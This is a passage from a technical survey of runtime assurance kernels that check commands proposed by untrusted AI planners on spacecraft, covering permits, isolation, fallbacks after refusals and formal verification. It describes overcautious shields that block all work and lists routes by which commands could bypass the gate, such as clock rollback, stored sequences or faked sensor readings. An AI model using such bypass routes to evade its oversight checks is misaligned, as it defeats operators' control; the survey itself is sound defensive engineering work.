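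Barma and colleagues give an example of a decision made three minutes before an eclipse. The panels supply 4.20 W, the basic load is 3.70 W, and the network would add 0.52 W, so the margin is −0.02 W and Glass Box flags the request. According to the paper, Glass Box then delays the task by six minutes, to a sunlit period after the eclipse. But six minutes later the satellite would be three minutes into the eclipse, and the request would fail the rule again. They expect solar power to recover to more than 4.5 W, but the rule requires at least 4.72 W. A delay also isn't one of the three defined verdicts.

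Each approved action has an explanation score, the sum of the weights of the rules it passed. The weights sum to 1 and approval requires every rule to pass, so every approved action scores exactly 1. The flagged request in the example scores 0.70, although the definition assigns scores only to approved actions. Operators would learn more from the margins, such as "20.3 percent against a floor of 20", which the proposed audit log could record.

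A smaller problem is that the radiation rule in the worked example compares a rate of bit flips with a limit on a probability, and the two have different units. Another is that the confidence rule uses a figure from the same network whose action it checks, and calculating that figure takes 20 runs of the network. The claim that checking time doesn't depend on the size of the network is therefore true for the comparisons, but not for calculating all of their inputs.

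Putting a few fixed rules between a neural network and the hardware is still a reasonable design, and the battery formula above could replace both faulty rules. Reviewers can miss errors like these because each rule looks sensible on its own, and only a worked example that includes an eclipse exposes the problem.

### The nearest design to a complete kernel

*ARIA*, published as source code by a developer known as dsremo, appears to be the closest spacecraft design to a kernel that joins signed intent, beliefs and constraints. A language model proposes actions by choosing from more than 55 software tools. A separate process, which the developer calls the constitution, returns "allow", "gate" or "deny" for each proposal, where "gate" means that an operator must confirm. It denies anything that no rule allows, and it never edits a proposal. Its rules list forbidden actions, actions that need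 two people, and ceilings on total resource use. The software loads these rules from a signed set of files, which it verifies at startup.

An approved call carries a token that binds the tool, a hash of its arguments, an expiry time and the issuer, and later components can recheck it. Each command also has a sequence number that must increase and a single-use number. The software updates budgets in one uninterruptible step, as the two-task example requires. An independent monitor checks every command that affects the hardware using fixed rules, statistical patterns and a different language model, and decides by a two-out-of-three vote. It can veto commands but not issue them, and if it stops communicating, the spacecraft enters safe mode.

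ARIA therefore has signed rules, constraints and something close to a permit. However, the rules are a standing code for the spacecraft, not a dated record of the current mission's purpose. ARIA also handles beliefs in less detail. It marks sensor data so that the language model won't treat them as instructions, and it checks for anomalies and spoofing, but the published description gives no error bounds or age limits that affect a decision.

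The bigger objection is ARIA's size. Its main source tree has 1,278 Python files. The part that has to be trusted is smaller, but it includes the Python interpreter and the operating system that keeps the processes apart, and nobody has proved any of it correct. The standard version also reaches its language model over the internet and uses a simpler rule-based substitute when there is no connection. All the claims come from the developer, who calls ARIA a research prototype and says none of it has flown. ARIA shows that one person can connect the parts in software, but not that the result is small enough to verify or reliable enough for flight.

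### Sequences, waypoints and actuator commands

A team has to choose which kind of command the kernel will check.

| | Command sequence | Waypoint | Actuator command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Turn, photograph, compress, transmit | Point the camera in this direction | Spin wheel 2 at 1,800 rpm |
| Comparison with intent | Goals, order and budgets | Target and pointing limits | Hardly possible |
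| Comparison with physical limits | Requires a simulation of the whole sequence | Requires a model of the controller below | Direct for torque and speed |
| Time for the check | Usually minutes | Usually seconds | A tenth of a second or less |
| Main weakness | The state may have changed before the later commands | Unnecessary refusals | No view of the purpose |

A spacecraft can stop partway through a command sequence. If a sequence opens a lens cover, turns the spacecraft, takes a photograph and closes the cover, an interruption after the turn leaves the camera exposed. The kernel therefore has to check that the fallback would be safe after every command, and the dispatcher has to check again before each command that the spacecraft is in the required state.

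At waypoint level, a gate can refuse or alter a waypoint. Hobbs and colleagues use the term "command reference governor" for a guardrail that alters the target. It changes the instruction sent to the controller and leaves the controller's output alone. If the proposer asks for a direction 44 degrees from the Sun, the governor might send the controller a direction 46 degrees from the Sun instead. This works when the controller comes from another supplier and the team can't access its internal commands.

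*Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models* (Takubo and D'Amico, 2026) uses a language-type model to turn the mission intent into a plan of behaviours, a second model to turn the plan into constraints on waypoints, and an optimiser to calculate a safe trajectory. In simulations of spacecraft flying close together, the optimiser found a solution in over 90 percent of cases. In the rest, a kernel would have no trajectory to check and would have to treat that as a refusal. Both models are untrusted, so a safe trajectory might still serve the wrong goal.

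For most missions, it makes sense for the kernel to issue one full permit per task, with physical bounds written into it. A small filter near the actuators enforces those bounds many times a second until the permit expires. This way, the kernel doesn't have to issue a permit for every change in wheel speed, and the filter can work without the mission intent.

### Isolating the kernel

A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides a processor into compartments and allows communication only through channels that engineers set up in advance. Such systems are often built on seL4, a microkernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. A program on seL4 can use a piece of memory, a device or a message channel only if it holds the matching capability, an access right that programs can't forge. The team would give the dispatcher the only capability for the thrusters. The proposer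 would get a channel for sending requests to the assurance kernel but no access to any hardware that moves the spacecraft.

seL4 needs a processor with a memory management unit, the circuit that keeps programs out of each other's memory. The ARM Cortex-M4, one of the chips on which Barma and colleagues plan to test Glass Box, doesn't have one. Existing flight software also needs some rearranging. *Trust Without Boundaries* cites work by Furgala and colleagues, who moved NASA's core Flight System to seL4 to strengthen isolation. If a team moved all the applications into one compartment, the proposer and the assurance kernel would still share memory, so each needs its own.

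A hypervisor runs several operating systems on one computer, so the existing flight software can stay almost unchanged in one partition while the assurance kernel runs in another. This is often the quickest option for a team with years of tested code, but the hypervisor is part of the trusted computing base, and some are large. The Aerospace Corporation recommends minimal hypervisors or microkernels that run the security checks in protected memory.

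The third choice is to put the kernel and the dispatcher on a separate small processor, wired between the main computer and the actuators. The proposer then shares no memory or processing time with them, and an attacker who completely took over the main computer could still only send proposals. The extra processor adds mass, uses power and can fail. If it fails, the thrusters stop too, so it needs a spare or a carefully protected way for the ground to bypass it.

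### Ways around the gate

Isolation achieves nothing if commands can reach the hardware by another path. These are the main ones to look for:

| Route | How to close it |
|---|---|
| Ground commands sent straight to a device | Send them through the dispatcher as well, with a closely guarded override |
| Stored command sequences | Check them when someone stores them, and again as each command runs |
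| Messages from other onboard software | Let devices accept commands only from the dispatcher |
| Changes to the clock or configuration tables | Keep the kernel's clock and limits in its own compartment |
| Restarting or replacing the kernel | Verify all software at startup, and send no commands while the kernel is down |
| Devices that write directly to memory | Restrict the addresses that each device can reach |
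| Fault-protection responses | Allow only short, reviewed responses, triggered by sensors that the proposer can't influence |

Several of these routes are open by design in the core Flight System. *Trust Without Boundaries* finds that any application can send commands over the shared message bus, restart other applications, get access to configuration tables and set the spacecraft's clock. Turning the clock back would make an expired permit valid again. Messages don't reliably identify their sender, so a device driver can't verify that a command came from the dispatcher. The startup process loads whatever programs its script lists, without checking where they came from.

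Stored sequences may have been on board since before the current intent took effect. The Aerospace Corporation recommends multi-factor authorisation for any new or changed sequence, which controls who can store one. But a sequence that was harmless when stored may be dangerous by the time it runs, so the dispatcher should treat each of its commands as a new request.

Fault protection needs a path that bypasses the kernel, because safe mode has to work when the kernel has crashed. But if the proposer can make a healthy battery look empty, it can use this path to trigger a turn toward the Sun that the kernel would have refused. Independent sensors make this harder, and fault responses should, where possible, still respect limits such as how close the camera may point to the Sun.

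### Late answers and flipped bits

The kernel must always return a decision before the action is due to begin, so engineers need to know its longest possible decision time, not the average. If no decision arrives in time, the dispatcher treats the action as refused. The battery formula takes a few arithmetic operations, whereas simulating a backup manoeuvre takes much longer and may need a limit on the number of steps. Barma and colleagues expect Glass Box to return a decision in under 10 milliseconds but leave the measurements to a later paper.

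The proposer can use up the kernel's time by sending too many requests. ARIA freezes an actuator for 60 seconds after three denials, which stops the excess requests but could also block a correct fourth request during an urgent manoeuvre. Reserving a fixed share of processor time for the kernel and capping requests per minute would be less disruptive. Separation kernels and hypervisors can both reserve processor time.

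Radiation can change the kernel's decision even when the software has no faults. For one type of memory in low Earth orbit, Barma and colleagues use a rate of about one flipped bit per 100,000 bits per day. At that rate, 100 kilobytes of unprotected memory would have about eight flipped bits a day. Most would do no harm, but one could lower the battery floor from 20 percent (10100 in binary) to 4 percent (00100), and the kernel would then permit the 20-minute task.

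A bit flip in a finished permit is less dangerous, because the authentication code no longer matches and the dispatcher rejects the command. The kernel should represent "permit" and "deny" by long patterns that differ in many bits, so that one flip can't turn one into the other. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips in the stored limits if the computer rereads the memory often enough to fix one flip before a second occurs in the same memory word.

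Running the check three times and taking the majority helps only if each copy has its own stored limits. Barma and colleagues point out that three copies of a neural network all give the same wrong answer if they read the same corrupted weights, and three copies of a kernel that read one corrupted battery floor would do the same. If the copies disagree about an ordinary task such as the classifier run, the dispatcher should refuse it, because losing nine minutes of image processing is less harmful than acting on a damaged limit.

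## What the spacecraft does after a refusal

When the kernel refuses an action, the spacecraft keeps moving and using power, and whatever else was already happening continues. *From Refusal to Recovery*, a paper on guardrails for generative AI, notes that systems that detect a hazard usually just decline to act, and that this isn't always safe.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) proves that a shield that halts a software agent at every step always meets its safety target, if the agent starts in a safe state. The paper calls this shield "safe and useless". On a spacecraft braking into orbit, it wouldn't be safe, because halting may lose the mission. Engineers therefore have to plan the response to each refusal as carefully as they plan the check.

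### The possible responses

| Response | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present state | A task that can be skipped | The present state may be draining the battery or closing on an object |
| Ask for another proposal | A faulty proposal, with time to spare | The proposer repeats its mistake until time runs out |
| Substitute a modified command | A thrust or turn rate slightly over its limit | The altered action no longer serves its purpose |
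| Switch to a simpler controller | A manoeuvre that has to continue | The simpler controller can't cope with the conditions |
| Enter safe mode | A suspected fault in the spacecraft itself | Mission work stops, and the spacecraft may drift |
| Wait for the ground | An irreversible action that isn't urgent | The answer comes too late |

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery guardrails, which prevent a particular violation but can't do the autonomous controller's job, from reversionary guardrails, which hand the job to a simpler trusted controller. Safe mode, the familiar choice, is a recovery guardrail. Slides from the University of Florida describe it as keeping a satellite safe while "destroying the mission", and propose switching between intermediate modes instead. The Aerospace Corporation's *The spacecraft shall recover to normal operations from a cyber-safe mode* recommends keeping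 authentication and encryption on in safe mode, since otherwise an attacker could benefit from triggering it.

Switching to a simpler controller after a refusal can make things worse. *Horizon-Dependent Tube MPC for Spacecraft Rendezvous on Elliptical Orbits* (2026) simulated a controller that passed control to a basic fallback whenever it could not find an acceptable command. Under the strongest disturbances, the fallback ran for an average of 9.5 steps per trial, and the median worst breach of the position limit was 1,960 m. A conventional controller with no guarantee exceeded the limit by only half a metre. The paper attributes the large breach to the fallback, so a team should test its fallback in the conditions that would trigger it.

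### A procedure for choosing

The choice of response depends first on the time to harm, which is how long the spacecraft can continue as it is before it breaks a hard limit or misses something essential. The kernel has less time than this to decide, because it must act while the fallback can still succeed, as *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of radio networks, points out. The kernel therefore needs to know the latest safe start, the last moment at which starting the fallback would still work.

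Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, show how to generate proofs that a monitor checks often enough and that the system returns to a lower risk within a set time. A spacecraft team needs both results before it can rely on a procedure like this one:

1. Calculate the latest safe start from the worst values within the beliefs' error bounds, and bring it forward by one checking interval.
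2. Rule out every response that the remaining charge or propellant can't support until the next ground contact.
3. If a low-level filter can correct the command within the bounds of an existing permit, use the correction.
4. If the action is irreversible and an answer from Earth can arrive before the latest safe start, wait for the ground.
5. Otherwise, send the proposer the failed rule and the margin, and let it try again a fixed number of times before the latest safe start.
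6. When that moment arrives, start the fallback. Continue with a simpler controller if stopping would lose the mission, and hold or retreat if stopping is safe. Use safe mode if the spacecraft itself may be faulty and its present path is safe without control.

The kernel should keep the fallback ready while it waits or sends another request, in case no answer comes. The team can make most of these choices before launch and store them in a table, which is easier to verify than a program that makes them in flight.

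### An imaging task

Suppose DEMOSAT-1, the invented flood-mapping satellite, has turned its camera toward the flood and its solar panels away from the Sun. The kernel refuses the photograph because the camera is too hot. The battery holds 33 watt-hours and must not drop below 24. The basic equipment draws 12 W, so the satellite can hold this attitude for 45 minutes. It doesn't need safe mode or help from the ground. The proposer can try again while the district is in view, perhaps with a later start. If that fails, the satellite should turn its panels back to the Sun to charge and try on another pass.

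*Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) simulated 1,000 runs of an Earth-observing satellite that switches between modes of operation. Without a shield, every run failed well before the ten-orbit limit, usually from loss of power, whereas every shielded run stayed safe. But in 20.4 percent of the states in the shield's model, no action could guarantee safety, so the shield has to intervene before the satellite reaches one of them.

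### A close approach

In the earlier approach example, the spacecraft moving at 0.5 m/s could enter the keep-out zone after 70 seconds if it did nothing, but the kernel must order braking within 10 seconds. A language model that takes 15 seconds to produce another proposal is therefore too slow, although a kernel that used only the 70-second time to harm would allow the attempt.

The best response to a refusal is to slow down early, as *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* recommends, or take another measurement while recovery is still possible. If the margin keeps shrinking, the spacecraft should retreat. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) describes an abort manoeuvre near the Moon that puts the spacecraft on a passively safe trajectory, which keeps it clear of its target without further thrust. Safe mode is a reasonable next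 step once the spacecraft is on such a trajectory.

Holding position can be difficult. *Reachability-Based Safe-Start Regions for Approach to a Tumbling Target* (2026) defines a limited set of states from which a simple controller can hold position within the permitted viewing cone. In earlier versions of the paper's simulation, the software shifted the spacecraft without thrust, so it recorded successful holds that should have been physically impossible. These shifts made up as much as 80 percent of the apparent fuel use. A fallback that has passed only in simulation is worth checking for similar errors.

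### An orbit-insertion burn

A spacecraft arriving at a planet has to brake to enter orbit, or it will fly past. Suppose it must lose 650 m/s and plans a 40-minute burn that removes 800 m/s, or 20 m/s per minute. If the engine is off for more than 7.5 minutes during the burn, the spacecraft won't be in orbit by the planned end. Burning for longer makes up only part of the loss, because the spacecraft is moving away from the point where braking works best.

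If the kernel refuses the proposer's request to change the burn, keeping the present state means continuing to fire the engine. A simple controller should hold the last permitted direction and stop the engine once the accelerometers have measured the planned change in speed. The permit must not expire during the burn, and a kernel crash must not cut off the engine. Only a danger that the operators ranked in advance as worse than missing the planet, such as an engine about to burst, should stop the burn early.

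Resuming the old plan after an interruption may not work. *Neural Costate Guidance for Autonomous Cislunar Low-Thrust Trajectory Generation* (2026) simulated outages on a transfer from Earth orbit to an orbit near the Moon. In two cases with an outage early in the first period of thrust, controllers that tried to follow the original trajectory missed the target orbit, but a neural network that replanned the rest of the journey reached it. In another case, the network's predictions became useless after five replans, and only a new numerical solution succeeded.

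The capable but untrusted proposer may therefore be best able to repair the trajectory. A low-thrust transfer leaves time to check the proposer's new plan, but an insertion burn may not. Before arrival, engineers could calculate restart plans for stoppages of different lengths, so that the simple controller only has to select one.

### When the fallback gets in the way

A fallback can also stop a controller that was about to solve the problem. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) tested a learned guidance system in the Basilisk spacecraft simulator. A small language model translates written commands into a planning language, a verifier screens them against constraints, and a learned controller adapts to faulty actuators. A runtime shield enforces nine rules about the system's behaviour over time. In one version, the shield responds with a latching safe hold, which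 stays in force even if the original problem goes away.

Within the range of faults used in training, the learned controller recovered from 97.8 percent of faults that made an actuator push the wrong way and 94.4 percent of those that changed the strength of its push. The best conventional adaptive controller recovered from 55 percent of the strength faults. Even so, the latching hold could suppress the learned controller, probably because the controller has to observe some wrong motion before it can work out the fault, and a spacecraft that is still adapting looks much like one that is out of control.

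Shojaei's remedy is a recovery-deadline certificate, which gives the controller a limited time to recover before the shield takes over. The certificate uses split-conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from test runs kept separate from training. In its standard form, engineers record n recovery times, sort them from shortest to longest, and take as the deadline the time in position

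k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the accepted chance that a recovery takes longer, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recoveries and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th time is 40 seconds, a new recovery from the same population will finish within 40 seconds with a probability of at least 95 percent. The shield can wait that long while the controller adapts, and then treat a continuing problem as a failure to recover.

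A deadline of this kind is an estimate of how long recovery takes, and the spacecraft may not survive that long without intervention. In the approach example, a 40-second deadline would be useless because braking has to start within 10 seconds. A kernel should intervene at the deadline or at the last moment when intervention can still keep the spacecraft safe, whichever comes first.

With the certificate, the learned controller remained "94.5% autonomous" while the shield still caught failures to recover. The abstract doesn't define what this is a percentage of. If it is a share of time, the shield would be in control for about 79 minutes a day, and if it is a share of runs, the shield intervened in about one run in 18. Either way, the figure measures how much the controller was left in charge, not how often the mission succeeded or the shield was right.

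Outside the training range, a retrained controller recovered from only 57 to 67 percent of faults, and training it on four times as much data from within the range made it worse. The deadline's statistical guarantee depends on future faults resembling the calibration runs, which engineers can arrange in a simulator but not in orbit. The system has constraints and a fallback, but no signed intent or permits appear in the abstract. The language model translated only 38 percent of newly phrased commands exactly, or 48 percent after retraining on more varied wording. A mistranslated command might be the wrong action even if it satisfies all nine rules.

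### Safe actions that make the mission impossible

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) studies commands that are physically safe but ruin the mission. In simulation, faulty commands made a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or waste the fuel budget it had for reaching its goal. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete the mission.

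They ran each method 108 times with faults:

| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission-fault detection rate | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Present mission state | 44 percent | 41 percent | 30.3 |
| Future vehicle safety | 48 percent | 0 | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA) | 40 percent | 0 | 49.6 |
| Simplex for vehicle safety | 44 percent | 0 | 1.4 |
| Future vehicle safety and mission | 73 percent | 59 percent | 5.4 |

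The success rates are uncertain by 8 or 9 percentage points either way. The monitors that considered only vehicle safety never detected a mission fault. Checking the current mission state detected faults, but often too late to help, so 30 fallbacks per run brought no improvement. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed for their own monitor, the fallback, which could only follow the lane and slow down, activated but wasn't enough.

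The percentages don't apply to spacecraft. A car can usually gain time by slowing down, but a spacecraft can't slow down to wait for a target it is flying past. Dense traffic, which contributed to 21 of the 30 failures, has no close equivalent in most orbits. Spacecraft can still have the same problem, though. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) simulated a spacecraft trying to reach one satellite while avoiding another that guarded it. Out of 1,000 runs, 940 succeeded, 16 ended in capture by the guard and 44 ran out of time. In several of the 44, the spacecraft stayed a fairly safe distance from the guard throughout.

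For a small satellite, a useful feasibility check can be simple. DEMOSAT-1 may take 20 images, and its most important goal needs six of the flood. Suppose it has already used 14 on farmland, including some spoiled by cloud. One more would be within the budget and physically safe, but only five images would remain for the flood. The kernel can prevent this by requiring

images left after the action ≥ images the flood goal still needs

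A refusal for this reason should lead to another proposal, never to safe mode. The intent also has to specify when to give up a goal. If cloud will cover the flood district until the record expires, this rule protects six images that nobody can use. A broader rule that every action must keep the goal achievable would block all further work.

### The cost of false refusals

In runs without faults, Tsai and Hariri's monitor rejected 1 to 11 percent of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The rate was 8 percent at the setting they considered the best compromise. Whether a mission could tolerate this depends mostly on what the spacecraft does after each refusal.

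Suppose a proposer submits 200 actions per operating day, meaning 24 hours in which the spacecraft is working, and the kernel wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of them. That is one false refusal per operating day. If each causes a 12-hour wait for the ground, every 24 hours of work come with 12 hours of waiting, and the mission loses 12/36, or one third, of its time. For n proposals per operating day, a false refusal rate f and a wait of w hours, the lost share is

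nfw / (24 + nfw)

| False refusal rate | Refusals per operating day | Time lost with a 12-hour wait | Time lost with a 10-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 percent | 0.1 | 4.8 percent | 0.07 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 1 | 33 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 8 percent | 16 | 89 percent | 10 percent |

At a false refusal rate of 0.5 percent, letting the proposer try again after 10 minutes saves more time than making the kernel ten times more accurate while keeping the 12-hour wait. It is also safer than loosening the limits, which would cause more false permits. These figures are averages, and some lost hours matter more than others. One false refusal during a flyby could lose more science than a dozen during routine imaging.

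A count of violations alone doesn't show whether the spacecraft can still do its work. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot arm whose shield received a string of zeros in place of the arm's position. That point lay inside a forbidden box, so the shield blocked every action. The robot committed no violations, but it also completed no tasks. A spacecraft team should therefore track completed work and successful recoveries along with the error rates it measures when verifying the kernel.

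### Handing control back

The release condition should be stricter than the condition that triggered the fallback, and the spacecraft should meet it for some time before leaving the fallback. Switching back and forth too quickly can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum dwell time, which is how long a controller must run before the next switch. The calculation is for linear systems, so a spacecraft team would have to calculate its own.

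A quiet period after a refusal doesn't prove that its cause has gone. s-FEAST, described in Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, returns control to the spacecraft's ordinary computing environment once it has pinpointed and addressed the danger. A new reading may be enough to clear a refusal caused by an old sensor reading, but after a suspected attack or a damaged thruster, a latch that only ground controllers can release is safer. The latch, like the intent's version number, has to survive a reboot.

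The proposer also needs a new permit. *HALO* (2026) required fresh evidence and authorisation after a denial in its drone simulations, and all five attempts to reuse an earlier authorisation were rejected. Of 48 recovery routes, 36 could proceed once the evidence was renewed, and policy ruled out the other 12. A fresh recovery took a median of 1.65 seconds. That delay hardly matters for a photograph, but it would use about a sixth of the 10 seconds available in the approach example.

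*AutoAgent0* (2026), a system for self-driving cars, resumes normal control only when a new proposal passes the check, and otherwise plans another recovery. On a spacecraft, the proposer could first run in shadow mode while the fallback stays in control, then carry out reversible tasks with lower speed and power limits, and finally regain full authority. If the fallback takes over again within a set period, the kernel should stop trying to restore the proposer's authority and wait for instructions from the ground.

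Operators already restore spacecraft in stages. During the 2026 recovery of the European satellite pair Proba-3, the ground team moved the coronagraph satellite from safe mode to a manual mode around the start of April, according to the supplier Redwire. Both satellites then received new software, and further maintenance updates followed before normal operations resumed. The team planned to wait until early June to restart formation flying, in which the two satellites must hold precise positions relative to each other.

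## Verifying the kernel

A team that relies on a kernel has to show that the kernel works. "The kernel is correct" is too broad to test, so it helps to split it into six claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Main methods | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every command to the hardware passes the gate | Proof of isolation, static analysis of which programs can reach each device | A route to the hardware that the model omits |
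| The rules express the requirements | Review by operators, worked examples, simulation | A hazard that nobody thought of |
| The code implements the rules | Proof, model checking | A faulty compiler or processor |
| A verdict arrives in time | Timing analysis | Delays caused by other software on the same processor |
| The fallback works whenever the kernel needs it | Proof over all reachable states, closed-loop testing | A spacecraft that behaves differently from its model |
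| The kernel adds no hazard of its own | Hazard analysis, fault injection | A combination of faults that nobody tried |

A proof covers every input that a mathematical model allows. Model checking automatically explores every state of a finite system and reports any path to a violation. Static analysis examines code without running it, for example to find arithmetic overflows. Timing analysis calculates the longest time the code could take on a particular processor. In fault injection, engineers flip bits, freeze sensors or reset the computer halfway through a decision. Closed-loop testing connects the kernel to a simulated spacecraft that responds to its verdicts.

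No mathematical method can fully establish that the rules express the requirements, because the requirements start in people's heads. Worked examples, such as the eclipse that exposed faulty rules in Glass Box, are often the easiest check.

### A checker for telecommand sequences

*Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2020) presents a small onboard program that accepts or rejects a whole sequence of telecommands before the satellite executes it. A sequence may contain thousands of time-tagged instructions, and operators can typically upload only four to eight times a day. A bad sequence can put the satellite into safe mode and stop its mission for hours or days.

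The team wanted operators to send short requests, such as "download this image". Onboard software would expand each request into as many as eleven telecommands and fit them into the existing schedule. Scheduling them is a difficult optimisation problem, because delaying one photograph may require the spacecraft to make a longer turn afterwards. The scheduler would need methods that are very hard to prove safe, so the team treats it as untrusted and checks only its output.

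The checker models the satellite as a set of small state machines, one for each device or function, including the camera, the memory, the radio equipment and attitude control. A machine stays in a steady state until a command arrives, then passes through one or more transient states that last a set time. Some conditions must hold when a command arrives, and others must hold while a machine is in a certain state. The checker rejects the whole command sequence if any condition fails or if a device receives a command it can't accept in its current state.

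For example, the modulator, which prepares data for the radio, may switch on only if the signal amplifier is already on. Suppose the amplifier takes three computer cycles to start and the modulator takes two. If a sequence switches on the amplifier at cycle 10 and the modulator at cycle 12, the checker rejects it. If the modulator command comes at cycle 14 instead, the sequence passes, and the download can start at cycle 16. The modulator must then stay on until the download ends.

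Mussot and colleagues wrote these rules in the Compact Satellite Model, a language they designed for the purpose. Three pages of requirements became two pages of code. Their software translates this code into Lustre, a language for control programs that run in fixed cycles, and a certified compiler then translates the Lustre into C. The software also draws the rules as a diagram, so that satellite engineers can compare them with the requirements without knowing formal methods, a review that took one day. An earlier version generated C directly, with annotations for a proof tool, but the annotations became too complex.

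The goal is soundness, meaning that every accepted sequence is safe, or at least as safe as one prepared on the ground. Mussot and colleagues call the checker provably correct, but the evidence is mixed. They defined the language's meaning formally and report that this makes it possible to prove their satellite model deterministic in time, so a sequence can unfold in at most one way. The certified compiler covers the step from Lustre to C, but people still have to compare the rules with the requirements and review the translation into Lustre. To increase confidence in that translation, the team suggests generating every minimal sequence that leads to an error and confirming that the checker rejects it. They report no error rates, run times or flight test.

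The result also assumes that devices take exactly their listed times and change state only on command. A modulator that reset itself would violate this assumption. The checker ignores memory addresses and the geometry of each photograph. It also doesn't model a battery, so the 40 percent charge limit on DEMOSAT-1, the invented flood-mapping satellite, would need a separate check. Compared with a permit gate, the design has constraints and a verdict but lacks signed mission intent, beliefs with error bounds, and permits.

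### The comparison with a bytecode verifier

The Java virtual machine, which may run programs from unknown sources, has a similar checker. Before a program starts, a bytecode verifier confirms that its instructions obey certain rules, such as never treating a number as a reference to an object. Users then don't have to trust the compiler that produced the program. Mussot and colleagues expect the same advantages on a satellite, where only the checker would have to be proved correct and engineers could add new kinds of request without changing the rest of the software.

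A satellite's telecommand sequence is in one respect easier to check than a Java program, because it has no branches and a single simulation covers everything it can do. A Java program has branches and loops, so the verifier must reason about many possible paths and may reject a harmless program. The satellite's advantage disappears if the plan contains choices, such as "take the photograph if the sky is clear". Ten such choices could produce 1,024 different sequences of events.

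In another respect, verifying the kernel is harder, because its rules concern physical hardware, such as an amplifier that may start late because it is cold. The bytecode verifier's rules concern a software-only machine that behaves as its designers defined it.

### An agent that acts on beliefs

The telecommand checker relies on the satellite's state being known. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, studied software that acts on beliefs, which may be wrong. One of their agents moves a satellite to its assigned position in a formation and switches a thruster to a second fuel line if the first one bursts.

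They changed the claim so that they could verify it without modelling the physical world. The usual safety claim is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad happens at any future moment. They verified claims of the form

□ B ¬bad

where B means "the agent believes". The agent must never choose something that it believes to be unsafe.

A separate layer of software turns measurements, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, into simple statements, such as "thruster x is broken". Dennis and colleagues read this layer's code to find every statement it could produce. The model checker ran the agent's actual program and, after each action, tried every combination of the statements chosen for that test.

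| Property checked | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no thruster failures, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, if one thruster may fail and the repair works | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
| If any of three thrusters may fail, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
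| The lead agent never believes it has given two satellites the same position | 1,563 | 11 minutes |

The first three results assume that the satellite's planning software works, and the first two also assume that its plans succeed. When the team tried to extend the second result to failures of all three thrusters, the problem became too large to solve in a reasonable time.

Model checking found errors that simulation and tests on laboratory satellites had missed. One occurred when a thruster broke after the agent had abandoned the manoeuvre, and another when a repaired thruster failed again. The team added plans for both cases.

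The verification does not cover the satellite's motion, controllers or sensors, or the layer that turns measurements into statements. It also treats reasoning as instantaneous and does not consider corrupted messages or malicious agents. Schiaparelli's rule for releasing its parachute could pass such a check, because the lander's software released the parachute only after calculating, wrongly, that the altitude was low enough. However, Dennis and colleagues state their assumptions as part of each theorem, where a reviewer can see them.

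Their agent proposed actions rather than checking them, but the method suits a kernel well. If a decision depends on six beliefs, each of which can be missing, out of date, within its limit or outside it, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. A model checker could run the kernel's code on all of them and confirm that it issues a permit only when all six beliefs are current and within their limits.

### What 454 theorems leave out

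*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) describes a kernel from the company Mashin for business software, such as an AI agent that handles refunds. The kernel was not designed for spacecraft, but it shows what remains unproved even after extensive verification. McCann uses "intent" to mean a single proposed action, not the operators' goals. The kernel allows each action, denies it or refers it to a person, and records the decision in a log whose entries are linked by hashes.

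The proofs use Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They contain 454 theorems in 12,227 lines, with no unproved placeholders. Among other things, they establish that no action takes place unless the kernel has allowed it, that every request adds one record to the log, and that the kernel always reaches a decision. The first result holds because only one rule in the programming language carries out actions, and that rule requires the kernel's approval. A program written in the language therefore can't bypass the kernel, but the theorem doesn't cover other software on the same computer.

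McCann lists five parts of the trusted computing base that lie outside the proof. The faults in the second column are illustrations.

| Part outside the proof | What a fault there could do |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine that runs the programs | Carry out an action without calling the kernel |
| The translation of the proved kernel into machine code | Produce a kernel that differs from the proved one |
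| The bridge between the kernel and other software | Pass the kernel the wrong action |
| The operating system | Let another program overwrite the kernel's memory |
| The hardware | Turn "deny" into "allow" |

The proof also doesn't show that the rules are right. If the operators meant to set a battery limit of 40 percent but wrote 4, the kernel can still enforce the 4 percent limit perfectly.

The theorem about the log is true but can mislead, because it treats an action and its record as a single step, while on a real computer they are separate. When McCann measured the kernel's speed, the database didn't force each record onto permanent storage immediately. A power failure could therefore erase the latest records without contradicting the theorem, and on a spacecraft investigators would want those records most.

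In timing tests on a fast Apple desktop or laptop processor, the kernel's median decision took 0.54 milliseconds, and 99 percent took less than 1.2 milliseconds. The theorem guarantees that the kernel finishes but sets no deadline, and the measurements don't establish the longest a decision could take. A spacecraft team would need a timing analysis for its own, much slower processor.

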